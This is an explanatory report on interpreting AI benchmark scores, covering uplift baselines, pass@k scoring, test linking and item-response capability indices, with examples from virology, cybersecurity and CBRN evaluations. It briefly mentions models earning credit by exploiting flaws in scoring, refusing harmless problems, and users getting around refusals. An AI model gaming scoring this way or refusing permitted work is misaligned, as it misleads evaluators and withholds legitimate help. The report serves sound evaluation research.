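# Comparing domain-specific AI test results with general capability and risk

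## Domain tests, general capability measures and hazard levels

A domain-specific evaluation tests an AI model in a single field, such as virology, hacking or mathematics. A score of 80% on a virology test means that the model answered 80% of one set of questions acceptably under one set of conditions. The score alone shows little about the model's overall ability or the harm it could help someone cause, and conclusions about either need separate evidence.

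This comparison involves three things that are easily confused. The first is the model's score on the domain test. The second is its general capability, a single number that researchers estimate from its results on many different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes one way to do this. The third is the hazard level, which describes what a model would have to do, or help a person do, for serious harm to become noticeably easier. One example is guiding an untrained person through the production of a dangerous virus. Developers write such descriptions into their safety policies as capability thresholds, and commit to stronger safeguards once a model reaches them.

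A hazard level alone does not establish risk, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The probability depends on factors that no test of a model can cover, such as how many people would attempt an attack and whether they could get the materials. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act nevertheless refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, as Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning*.

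### How a benchmark score arises

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The ability that its designers want to measure, as distinct from the score, is called the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) illustrates this with GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark whose construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are grade-school word problems, and a model gets credit when its answer exactly matches the reference answer.

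A score can fail to reflect the construct for ordinary reasons. If a model saw the questions during training (contamination), it may be reciting the answers. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds that answer keys contain mistakes, and that paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem can alter results drastically. Bean and colleagues point out that an exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers. They reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measures its construct, and that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. A written virology test may likewise measure only the part of a virologist's skill that can be put in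 writing.

The scoring rule matters as much as the questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short problems that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each model tried each problem six times without tools, and another model marked the answers against a reference. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 91.2% of the time. The problems come in groups of four closely related versions, and a stricter rule gives a group credit only if four attempts at each version all succeed. The same answers score 63.0% under that rule and 99.3% under a lenient rule that requires only one success in the sixteen attempts.

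Which of these scores is most relevant depends on how the model is used. The strict score matters most to someone who wants to automate a task and leave it running unsupervised. If an attacker can retry until something works, the lenient score better reflects what they could achieve.

### Elicitation and saturation

Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, computing budget and additional training that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Its effect can be large. Kelly and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's strict score from 35.3% to 67.6% without changing the model itself, by increasing its reasoning effort (roughly, how much working it may do before it answers) from a low setting to the highest.

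Refusals also lower scores. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of attempts, all on harmless problems, and those refusals alone lowered its strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%. The effect may be much larger on a virology test, where safety training makes refusals more likely. Testers concerned with danger need to know what a model could answer if it didn't refuse, because a determined user may find a way around the refusals.

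A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum attainable score that the test can no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) separates this from stagnation, where the top scores are also too close together to tell apart statistically but are not near the ceiling. A better model may end stagnation. The paper found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 text benchmarks. However, its index measures how close the top scores are to each other and uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so some of the 29 may only be stagnating.

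If all the best models score 80% on a test, it can still measure further progress if the remaining questions are very hard, but not if a fifth of the answer key is wrong. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that when designers replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, the human scores from the old version lose most of their use. A claim that a model is "better than the experts" may therefore hold only for the old test.

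### Order and distance

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales by the operations they permit, and researchers now apply his classification to AI. An ordinal scale gives only order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the runner in second place may have come in a tenth of a second behind the winner or ten minutes behind. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal amounts. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, since the rise from 10 to 15 degrees is as large as the rise from 20 to 25.

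Benchmark percentages are an interval scale when they count correct answers, but usually only an ordinal scale when they measure ability, because the questions differ in difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes an S-shaped relation between capability and score, in which the score stays near zero while the test is far too hard for the model, climbs fairly steadily, and flattens out near 100%. If that curve is the standard logistic one, a ten-point gain from 85% to 95% takes about three times as much added capability as a ten-point gain from 50% to 60%.

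A capability scale that researchers estimate from such a curve is supposed to fix this, and *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists a score of this kind as its example of an interval scale. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports a standing objection to such scales. Any transformation that keeps the estimated abilities in the same order yields an equally valid statistical model, so the equal steps come from the researchers' choice of curve and may not correspond to anything in the AI models. This objection doesn't affect rankings, but it is more of a problem for claims about how much or how quickly a model's ability has changed.

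### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than with the best alternative available to them. That alternative is called the baseline, and uplift can't be calculated without specifying it.

In a hypothetical test, novices complete a laboratory protocol 10% of the time with no help, 30% with internet search, 40% with last year's model and 45% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 35 percentage points over no help, 15 over internet search and 5 over last year's model. Last year's model is a poor baseline for measuring how AI has changed the overall danger, but it may be the right choice for a developer deciding whether one more release makes things worse. That comparison is close to what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, the increase beyond the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. However, many successive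 releases can each add 5 points, and no single comparison with the previous model will show the total.

Organizations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute applies it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means a change between versions of a model, with no people involved. According to the same paper, many capability thresholds do not specify whether the people in the comparison already have access to AI.

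Safety studies usually use internet search as the baseline, but it is becoming harder to keep that baseline free of AI help. Search engines now include AI-written answers, and participants in the comparison group can consult a chatbot outside study hours, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns. Both would make the measured uplift too small.

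A single study can support very different conclusions depending on the baseline. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. However, the models by themselves often did better than the novices using them.

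### Four inferences from a domain score

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), recommends checking any claim by identifying what is being claimed, what was tested, and whether the two match. This follows a principle from Salaudeen and colleagues that the wider the gap between what was tested and what is claimed, the stronger the evidence has to be. Their example is a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is a modest step to conclude that the model can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, and a much larger one to conclude that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. People draw four kinds of conclusion from domain scores, and the gap is different for each.

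Claiming that one model is better than another requires only an ordinal scale, but the comparison must use the same questions, the same scoring rule and comparable elicitation, and the difference must be larger than the noise. The usual formula for the standard error of a score *s* on *n* questions is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which gives 4 percentage points for a score of 80% on 100 questions. At the usual 95% level, and treating the two results as independent, two models that both score around 80% would have to differ by about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 questions, 3.5 points would be enough. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks in their review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the results of Kelly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on the strict score, 67.6% to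 63.0%, but each figure has a margin of nearly 8 points either way, so the difference is too small to call one of them more reliable.

The claim that a model is ahead of trend is about distance, so ordinal scores are not enough to support it. It requires results from a series of earlier models, on something close to an interval scale, and an estimate of how much individual models normally scatter around the trend line. It must also specify which trend is meant. A model's virology score can be well above what its release date would predict and still be what one would expect from its general capability. In that case, the high score reflects the model's overall capability rather than a particular strength in virology.

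A test score alone does not show that a model has crossed a danger level, because most thresholds are written in words rather than as scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold, which depends on whether a model gives a non-expert "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" toward a working weapon. The developer's framework does not define how much uplift counts as material. To judge whether a score of 80% crosses such a threshold, a developer needs an account of the steps that lead to the harm, tests that cover those steps, a cutoff fixed in advance, and reason to believe that elicitation brought out most of what the model can do. A high score on one step does not show whether the model can help with the others. A low score is more informative if the attacker can neither skip that step nor get help with it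 elsewhere, provided that the testers tried hard to elicit the ability.

A score that a model earns by itself cannot establish that the model will change what people can do, because that claim is about people. The direct evidence is a trial in which researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model and then compare their results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows how many choices go into such a trial for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The researchers set a minimum and a maximum level of education for the "non-experts" in most of the fields they covered. One group planned an attack on paper with a search engine and revised the plan the next day with the model. A second group had only the search engine, and a third had the model from the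 start. This design distinguishes help with writing a new plan from help with improving an existing one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them.

A good plan does not guarantee a completed experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested novices in a laboratory and found that access to models made no significant difference to whether they completed the core tasks. This result is much less alarming than Zhang's computer-based one. Such trials are slow and expensive, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) warns against treating one result as a lasting baseline for AI in general, because the systems change quickly. The trial of mid-2025 models came out in February 2026, and developers have since released several generations of models.

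## Checking whether two scores can be compared

Published AI scores often come from different questions, scoring rules or settings, because developers choose their own testing conditions, run only part of a benchmark or keep a test private. Comparing such scores requires either linking the tests statistically or finding out how the conditions differed and correcting for the difference.

### Four kinds of link

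This problem arose in school testing long before it arose in AI. In 1997 the US Congress asked the National Research Council, an advisory body, whether scores from existing state and commercial tests could go on a single scale. *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), a chapter of the council's resulting report, describes four kinds of link between tests. It builds on earlier work by Linn (1993) and on Mislevy's *Linking Educational Assessments* (1992). Mislevy had already warned that statistical methods cannot make all tests comparable.

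Equating is the strictest kind of score linking. It applies to two forms of a single test, such as successive forms of the SAT, that share a specification, are about equally difficult and reliable, and run under the same conditions. Linear equating shifts and stretches the scores on form X until their mean and standard deviation match those on form Y, so a score one standard deviation above the mean on X becomes the score one standard deviation above the mean on Y. Equipercentile equating matches the whole distributions, so the score at the 90th percentile on X becomes the score at the 90th percentile on Y. If the equating succeeds, a score on either form can replace a score on the other for any purpose.

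Calibration connects tests that share a framework but differ in length or difficulty, such as a short screening version and the full test. A common method, item response theory, estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test-taker together.

Projection predicts the score on one test from the score on another, and the two tests need not measure the same thing. It uses the same formula as linear equating, except that it multiplies the distance from the mean by the correlation between the tests. Suppose two benchmarks each have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points, and their scores correlate at 0.8. A model with 90% on the first has a projected score of 82% on the second. But a model with 82% on the second has a projected score of only about 76% on the first, because each prediction pulls the score back toward the average. A projected score is therefore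 a best guess and cannot replace a real one.

Moderation, the weakest kind of linking, connects different tests that different groups have taken, either by lining up the two score distributions or by asking judges which scores represent equivalent performance. The National Research Council considers the result valid only for very general comparisons.

*Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark by Kelly and colleagues, has 112 public problems and 432 private ones. Both sets come from one pool and share the same design and marking, but the public set is about a quarter the size of the private one, so its scores are noisier. This difference alone moves a link between the two sets from the strictest category to calibration. Most comparisons between AI benchmarks involve tests that different teams designed for different purposes. A general capability index applies the mathematics of calibration to such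 tests, although they have no common framework.

### Which conditions AI benchmarks meet

Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, lists six requirements for equating. The two tests must measure the same construct, run under the same conditions, and be equally and highly reliable. The link must be symmetrical, so that converting a score to the other test and back returns the original. Test-takers at any level of ability should be equally well served by either test. The link should be the same whichever population researchers use to estimate it. Moses describes these requirements as aspirational, and even school tests don't meet them perfectly.

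Symmetry is the easiest requirement to satisfy, since linear and equipercentile methods guarantee it. Equal reliability is harder to achieve. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by the AI research group Epoch AI, draws on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks of very different sizes, including Cybench with 40 tasks and CyberGym with 1,507. By the usual formula, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points on Cybench and 1.3 on CyberGym. Converting between the two scales can't remove the extra noise from the Cybench scores.

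*Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* treats equal reliability as more of a convenience than a requirement. The usual argument for requiring it, which the National Research Council recounts, is that a weak student who can choose between two forms should pick the less reliable one, because it offers a better chance of an undeserved high score. Students rarely get that choice, but AI developers do, since they decide which benchmarks to run and which results to publish. California once considered letting school districts choose among several linked tests, with money for schools that scored well. Critics feared that districts would pick whichever test best matched their curriculum, and the state settled on a single test.

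The results of Kelly and colleagues show that how AI models compare can depend heavily on which test they take. On the strict score, which requires every attempt at a group of related problems to succeed, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and GPT-6.1 Sol both get 93.3% on the mathematical and rule-following problems, but 47.9% and 67.9%, respectively, on the visual problems. A link that predicted visual scores from scores on the other half of the benchmark would give both models the same visual score, so it would be wrong by at least 10 percentage points for at least one of them.

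That is also why the choice of population matters. Equating functions are by definition the same in every population (Dorans and Holland, 2000, *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*), but a link between tests that cannot be equated may change from one group to the next. When researchers linked North Carolina's mathematics test to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of student achievement, they had to adjust the link by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. The link predicted statewide results fairly well but was not suitable for individual students. A later study of four states found that a linked score for one student had a 95% confidence interval almost two standard deviations wide. Claims about AI usually concern a single model, so the relevant accuracy is that of individual scores.

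It is also unclear what population a few hundred AI models represent. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Many entries were retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Treating these related models as independent makes estimates look more precise than they are and biases them toward the largest model families. Who submitted a model explained about 9% of the variation relevant to its rank, more than the model's architecture did. A link between two scores across 300 models may therefore rest on far fewer independent cases, and a model trained in a new way may not belong to the same population.

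Links also go out of date. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP, apparently because teaching moved toward what the state tests covered. The old link then overstated how well students would do on NAEP. The same would happen to a link between two AI benchmarks if developers trained their models for one and ignored the other.

The most direct way to link two tests' scores is to give both tests to the same group. Students get tired, and the first test can give away answers to the second, but an AI model can start each test fresh, so the method requires only computing time. The main obstacle is access. For instance, OpenAI's simulated networks for hacking tests are internal, and the security company XBOW has published results on its private benchmark for only six models.

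In practice, scores come close to meeting the conditions for equating only when they come from two versions of the same benchmark. A link between different benchmarks is at best a prediction. A reasonable way to check it is to estimate the link without one developer's models and see how well it predicts their scores. *Uncommon Measures* (National Research Council, 1999) leaves it to the people who use a link to decide how much imprecision they will tolerate. A link that is too imprecise to rank two close competitors may still show that one generation of models is well ahead of another.

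### A checklist of testing conditions

Even on a single test, small changes in procedure can affect scores. In 1984 the organizers of NAEP changed several details of how they measured reading. The next results, in 1986, showed large losses among 9- and 17-year-olds. Later studies found several very small effects that together made a substantial difference, though none could have caused the drop alone.

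AI tests have more settings that can vary. Epoch AI combined scores from several developers and institutes into a cybersecurity index, and its data notes show what people need to check when comparing such scores.

| What to check | Examples from the cybersecurity benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Most tests count one attempt per task (pass@1). Anthropic's SCONE-Bench uses pass@8, OpenAI's capture-the-flag set pass@12 and OpenAI's simulated networks pass@16. |
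| Computing budget | For the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, Epoch AI kept only runs with 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). The exception was GPT-4o, which stopped improving well before its 10-million limit. |
| Tasks included | OpenAI runs 34 of the 40 web applications in CVE-Bench, and mostly only the hardest tier of its capture-the-flag set. |
| Information and help | OpenAI's CVE-Bench runs withhold the source code and any description of the weakness. CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym supply a description. |
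| Version of the test | OpenAI used one capture-the-flag setup up to its model o3 and a rebuilt one from GPT-5 onward. |
| Version of the model | Some results for Claude Mythos Preview come from an early internal version and others from the version that partners received in April 2026. |
| Unit of the score | ExploitBench gives partial credit for up to 16 capabilities per task. ExploitGym gives one point or none. XBOW publishes odds. |
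| Attainable maximum | Epoch AI puts it at about 95% on CyberGym and 65% on ExploitGym. |

A reader can resolve some of these differences with arithmetic. Odds of 4 to 1 are a success rate of 80%, and if two developers ran different subsets of a benchmark but published results task by task, the reader can compare the tasks both ran. In other cases the necessary number is missing. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview completed one of its simulated networks in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model completed it in none. But the benchmark's score is the average number of steps a model completes, which the institute did not publish. Epoch AI therefore had to leave the result out of its index, although it was strong evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead.

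Comparing scores from different versions of a model requires a new test. The early version of Mythos Preview was about level with GPT-5.5 in Epoch AI's analysis, and the April version was much stronger, so people who disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was a real advance were sometimes describing different versions. A product name alone therefore doesn't identify which version someone tested.

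Changing the reasoning effort can reverse the ranking of two models. At the highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra beats the older GPT-6 Astra by 9 points on the strict score of Kelly and colleagues, 92.4% to 83.4%. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra loses at least 18 points and GPT-6 Astra loses only 2.5, which puts the older model ahead by at least 6. The effect also depends on the type of problem. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort cuts its score on mathematical and rule-following problems from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on visual problems only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A reader therefore can't correct a low-effort score by adding a fixed number of points.

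The way designers chose the tasks can also affect a comparison. Kelly and colleagues kept a problem only if at least one model from a small panel had failed it. This would make a comparison with those models unfair, but none of the five original panel models is among the 18 in the main results. Selection also affects comparisons with people. They solved the original problems 90.8% of the time, but the designers had already removed every problem that fewer than three of four people solved. Each person tried a problem only once, and nobody tried the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the strict score.

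Testers need to check successes as well as failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from a nonprofit evaluator, describes how staff look for runs in which the model earned credit by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and rescore them after human review. They also check that the model had a large enough token budget. If two testers score these exploits differently, their results can differ even though the models behaved identically.

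When no correction is possible, the direction of the bias may still show which model is better. More attempts and larger budgets generally raise scores. If one model solves 60% of the tasks with a single attempt each and another solves 55% with eight, the first model is ahead, subject to sampling noise, because equal conditions would widen its lead. If the model with eight attempts scores higher, the comparison is inconclusive.

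### Ceilings below 100%

ExploitGym contains 898 real software vulnerabilities. The model gets a description of each and must use the vulnerability to run code of its choosing on the target system. Nobody filtered the collection to ensure that this is always possible. The designers told Epoch AI they think it is possible for 60% to 70% of the vulnerabilities, and Epoch AI used the midpoint of 65%, or 583.7 tasks.

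A model that succeeds on 292 of the 898 tasks has a raw score of 32.5%. Dividing by the estimated ceiling of 583.7 tasks instead gives an adjusted score of 50%. The two ends of the designers' range for the ceiling give 54% and 46%, so adjusting the score changes it much more than the uncertainty about the ceiling does.

Dividing every score on a benchmark by the same ceiling keeps the models in the same order but changes how much room for improvement seems to be left. With a ceiling of 65% on ExploitGym, a model with a raw score of 60% has solved 92% of the solvable tasks. The adjustment also matters when fitting an S-shaped curve to the scores, because such a curve treats 50% as the point where a model's capability matches the test's difficulty. With raw scores, the model with 292 successes would seem to be well short of that point.

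The ceiling is an estimate. Epoch AI set CyberGym's at 95% because about 5% of its vulnerabilities have descriptions that are too vague, but it suspects the true ceiling is lower. CyberGym asks models to crash a program through one particular weakness, but its instructions do not make this very clear. According to Anthropic, leading models cause a crash more than 95% of the time when any weakness counts. Some failures may therefore come from misunderstanding the task, so a small gap between two models near the top of CyberGym is weak evidence that one is better at hacking. ExploitBench's ceiling is less uncertain because its designers chose 41 vulnerabilities that they knew or strongly suspected an attacker could fully exploit.

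### One attempt, several attempts and every attempt

A pass@12 score counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it fails all 12 with probability 0.8¹², or about 7%, so its pass@12 score would be about 93%. The same calculation gives 83% for pass@8 and 97% for pass@16.

Those figures are far too high for most real benchmarks, because the 20% is an average and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. Suppose the model always solves 10% of the tasks, never solves 70%, and solves the remaining 20% half the time. Its average is still 20%, but 12 attempts raise its score only to about 30%. If it always solved a fifth of the tasks and never solved the others, extra attempts would not raise its score at all. So a pass@1 score of 20% is compatible with any pass@12 score from 20% to 93%.

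METR found a split of this kind when it tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. If it solves the rest half the time on average, its pass@1 score is 50%. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, its pass@12 score would then be almost exactly 100%. Because the model always failed on a third of the tasks, the real figure would be nearer 67%. It might be somewhat higher, because METR usually runs each task six times, and a model that solves a task one time in ten will fail all six runs more than half the time.

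Kelly and colleagues measured the effect directly. The "if independent" columns in the table below show the values expected from each model's single-try score if the model were equally likely to solve every problem.

| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | If independent | All four tries | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 91.5% |
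| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 100.0% | 87.8% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 99.0% | 52.6% | 22.3% |

Retrying raises the score much less than the simple formula predicts, and requiring every try to succeed also lowers it much less than predicted. GPT-6.2 Astra almost always gets a given problem either right every time or wrong every time, so three more tries add a tenth of a point.

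The sound way to calculate pass@k starts from the results on each task. If a model solved a task *c* times in *n* attempts, its pass@k on that task is the probability that a random selection of *k* of those attempts includes at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. OpenAI makes 16 attempts at each capture-the-flag exercise and reports pass@12, so under this formula an exercise that the model solved once would count as 75% solved. But OpenAI's description refers to the "best set of rollouts". If that means the best 12 of the 16 attempts, an exercise solved once would get full credit, and the score would be pass@16. Two laboratories could therefore both report pass@12 but calculate it differently.

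The strict counterpart, pass^k, is the probability that all *k* attempts selected from *n* succeed. If *c* of the *n* attempts succeeded, it equals C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*). The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested answer 96% to 98% of the problems correctly on a single try, but they average 85.8% under the strict rule for whole groups of related problems.

The choice of rule also changes how far apart two models appear. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the strict score, although both gaps come from the same answers. Across all 18 models, the difference between a model's lenient and strict scores ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Strict scoring is therefore useful for separating models whose single-try scores have bunched near the top of a benchmark. But a strict score from one benchmark cannot be compared with a single-try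 score from another. A reader who sees only the two percentages could easily conclude that the first benchmark is harder.

On average, about half of what the models lose under the strict rule comes from problems they failed on all six tries, and about half from problems they solved on only some tries. Retrying and choosing the best answer can help only with the second half. The persistent failures are also surprisingly isolated. When one of the top 12 models failed any problem in a group of four related ones, it usually failed only one and solved the other three on every try. So repeated failure on one problem does not show that a model lacks the underlying skill. Testers who use only one problem per skill could easily misjudge a model, however many times they run the benchmark.

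### Published tests of outdated models

Another problem is that scores in the research literature often come from models well behind the best one available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched 112,303 records of papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and identified 18,574 that evaluate language models. It measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general capability index on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In the 12,668 papers that could be placed on this scale, the best model tested was typically 10.45 points below the best publicly available model at the time of testing, about half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The gap is growing by about 4 points a year.

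The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Gringras and Salahshoor found a testing date in only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they examined, so they had to estimate it for most of the others. Among the 746 papers that do state a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap is only 3.52 points. These papers may come from more careful researchers who also use better models, or the estimated dates may exaggerate the gap in the other papers. Either way, the typical paper tested models that were already behind the frontier before the paper came out.

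Besides using older models, researchers also test the smaller or cheaper version of a model when its developer offers a stronger one, and they often don't report the settings. Among papers on models that can reason before answering, only 21.2% of full texts state whether reasoning was on or off. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts present their conclusions as about "AI" in general. A reader might then take a result from a small, older model without tools as evidence of what the best current systems can do.

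Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so their audit does not show that newer models would have done better. It does affect how much weight old results deserve. If a paper reports that a model succeeded at a task, later and stronger models can probably do it too. A reported failure is much weaker evidence about current models, especially if the paper doesn't describe the settings. Judging current AI from a published domain score requires knowing exactly which model produced it and how that model's general capability compares with today's best. A virology score from a model 10 ECI points behind the frontier can still help estimate how virology scores rise with general capability, but it should not be used as an estimate of the best current model's score.

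## Placing benchmarks and models on one capability scale

Most AI models have scores on only a few of the published benchmarks, and two models released a couple of years apart may have no benchmarks in common. A general capability index deals with this by using all the available scores together to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. The main public example, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

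### Item response theory

The index takes its mathematics from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In the simplest version, each student has an ability, each question (or "item") has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

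A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two raise it to 88%. Each unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every question. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that chess ratings use almost the same formula, with another player in place of the question.

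Questions differ in how sharply they separate strong students from weak ones, so most applications add a slope for each question. The ECI uses this version but treats a whole benchmark as one question, with the percentage score in place of the chance of a correct answer. It does this because results for individual questions are often unavailable, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, aimed to cover as many benchmarks as possible. However, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the models' answers would be the same.

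Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the resulting formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope reflects how much the tasks within a benchmark vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, a small increase in capability takes models from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them, so the slope is steep. If the tasks range from easy to very hard, the score rises gradually with capability.

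Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming on unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The last two rows of scores in the table extend the example to stronger models.

| Capability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
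|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 165 | 83% | 98% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The formula also works in reverse:

capability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

A score of 59% on WeirdML implies a capability of 145.4 + 0.364/0.08, or about 150. A score of 72% on ARC-AGI is 13 percentage points higher but also implies a capability of about 150 (145.4 + 0.944/0.21).

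ARC-AGI, the steeper benchmark, is more precise near its difficulty level. If the model had scored five percentage points higher by luck, its estimated capability would rise by 2.6 ECI points on WeirdML but only 1.3 on ARC-AGI. Far above that level, WeirdML is more precise. Models at 165 and 170 ECI differ by about one percentage point on ARC-AGI, which noise can easily hide, but by five on WeirdML.

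### Comparing models that share no benchmark

Suppose model P was tested only on an easy benchmark and scored 60%, while model Q was tested only on a hard one and scored 40%. A third model scored 80% on the easy benchmark and 30% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, the third model's capability is 13.9 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 8.5 points below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 22.3 points harder. P's capability is 4.1 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty, and Q's is 4.1 points below the hard one's. Q is therefore about 14 points more capable than P, despite its lower score.

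If several models have taken both benchmarks, the slopes can be estimated instead of assumed. For example, if the odds of success between one model and another triple on the first benchmark and increase ninefold on the second, the second slope is twice as steep.

The comparison between P and Q is only as accurate as the third model's scores. If its true level on the easy benchmark was 70% and contamination raised the score to 80%, the real gap between P and Q is 9 points, not 14. The index averages over many such connecting models, which reduces the effect of any one, but the data are sparse. The Rosetta Stone paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

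Epoch AI adjusts the scores before fitting anything. Random guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so after adjustment 25% becomes zero and 62.5% becomes 50%. If a benchmark has known errors, Epoch AI also divides the scores by the highest attainable score, as it did for ExploitGym. Such errors can be common. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in its three lower tiers. When a model has several scores on one benchmark, such as scores at different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI keeps the highest. The index therefore estimates what a model can do with good settings, and an ordinary user may get worse results.

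### Why the scale needs two anchors

From scores, we can estimate only the differences between capability and difficulty. Adding 10 points to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty would leave those differences unchanged, so the expected scores would stay the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes would also leave expected scores unchanged. Someone therefore has to choose a zero point and a unit, as Celsius did for temperature.

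The Rosetta Stone paper set its scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 on that scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sets its scale with those two models instead, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit on the paper's scale therefore equals about 24 ECI points (20 divided by 0.84), and GPT-4o's score of 1.77 converts to 129.

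Because the zero point is arbitrary, ratios mean nothing on this scale. GPT-5 is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### The Bayesian fit and its intervals

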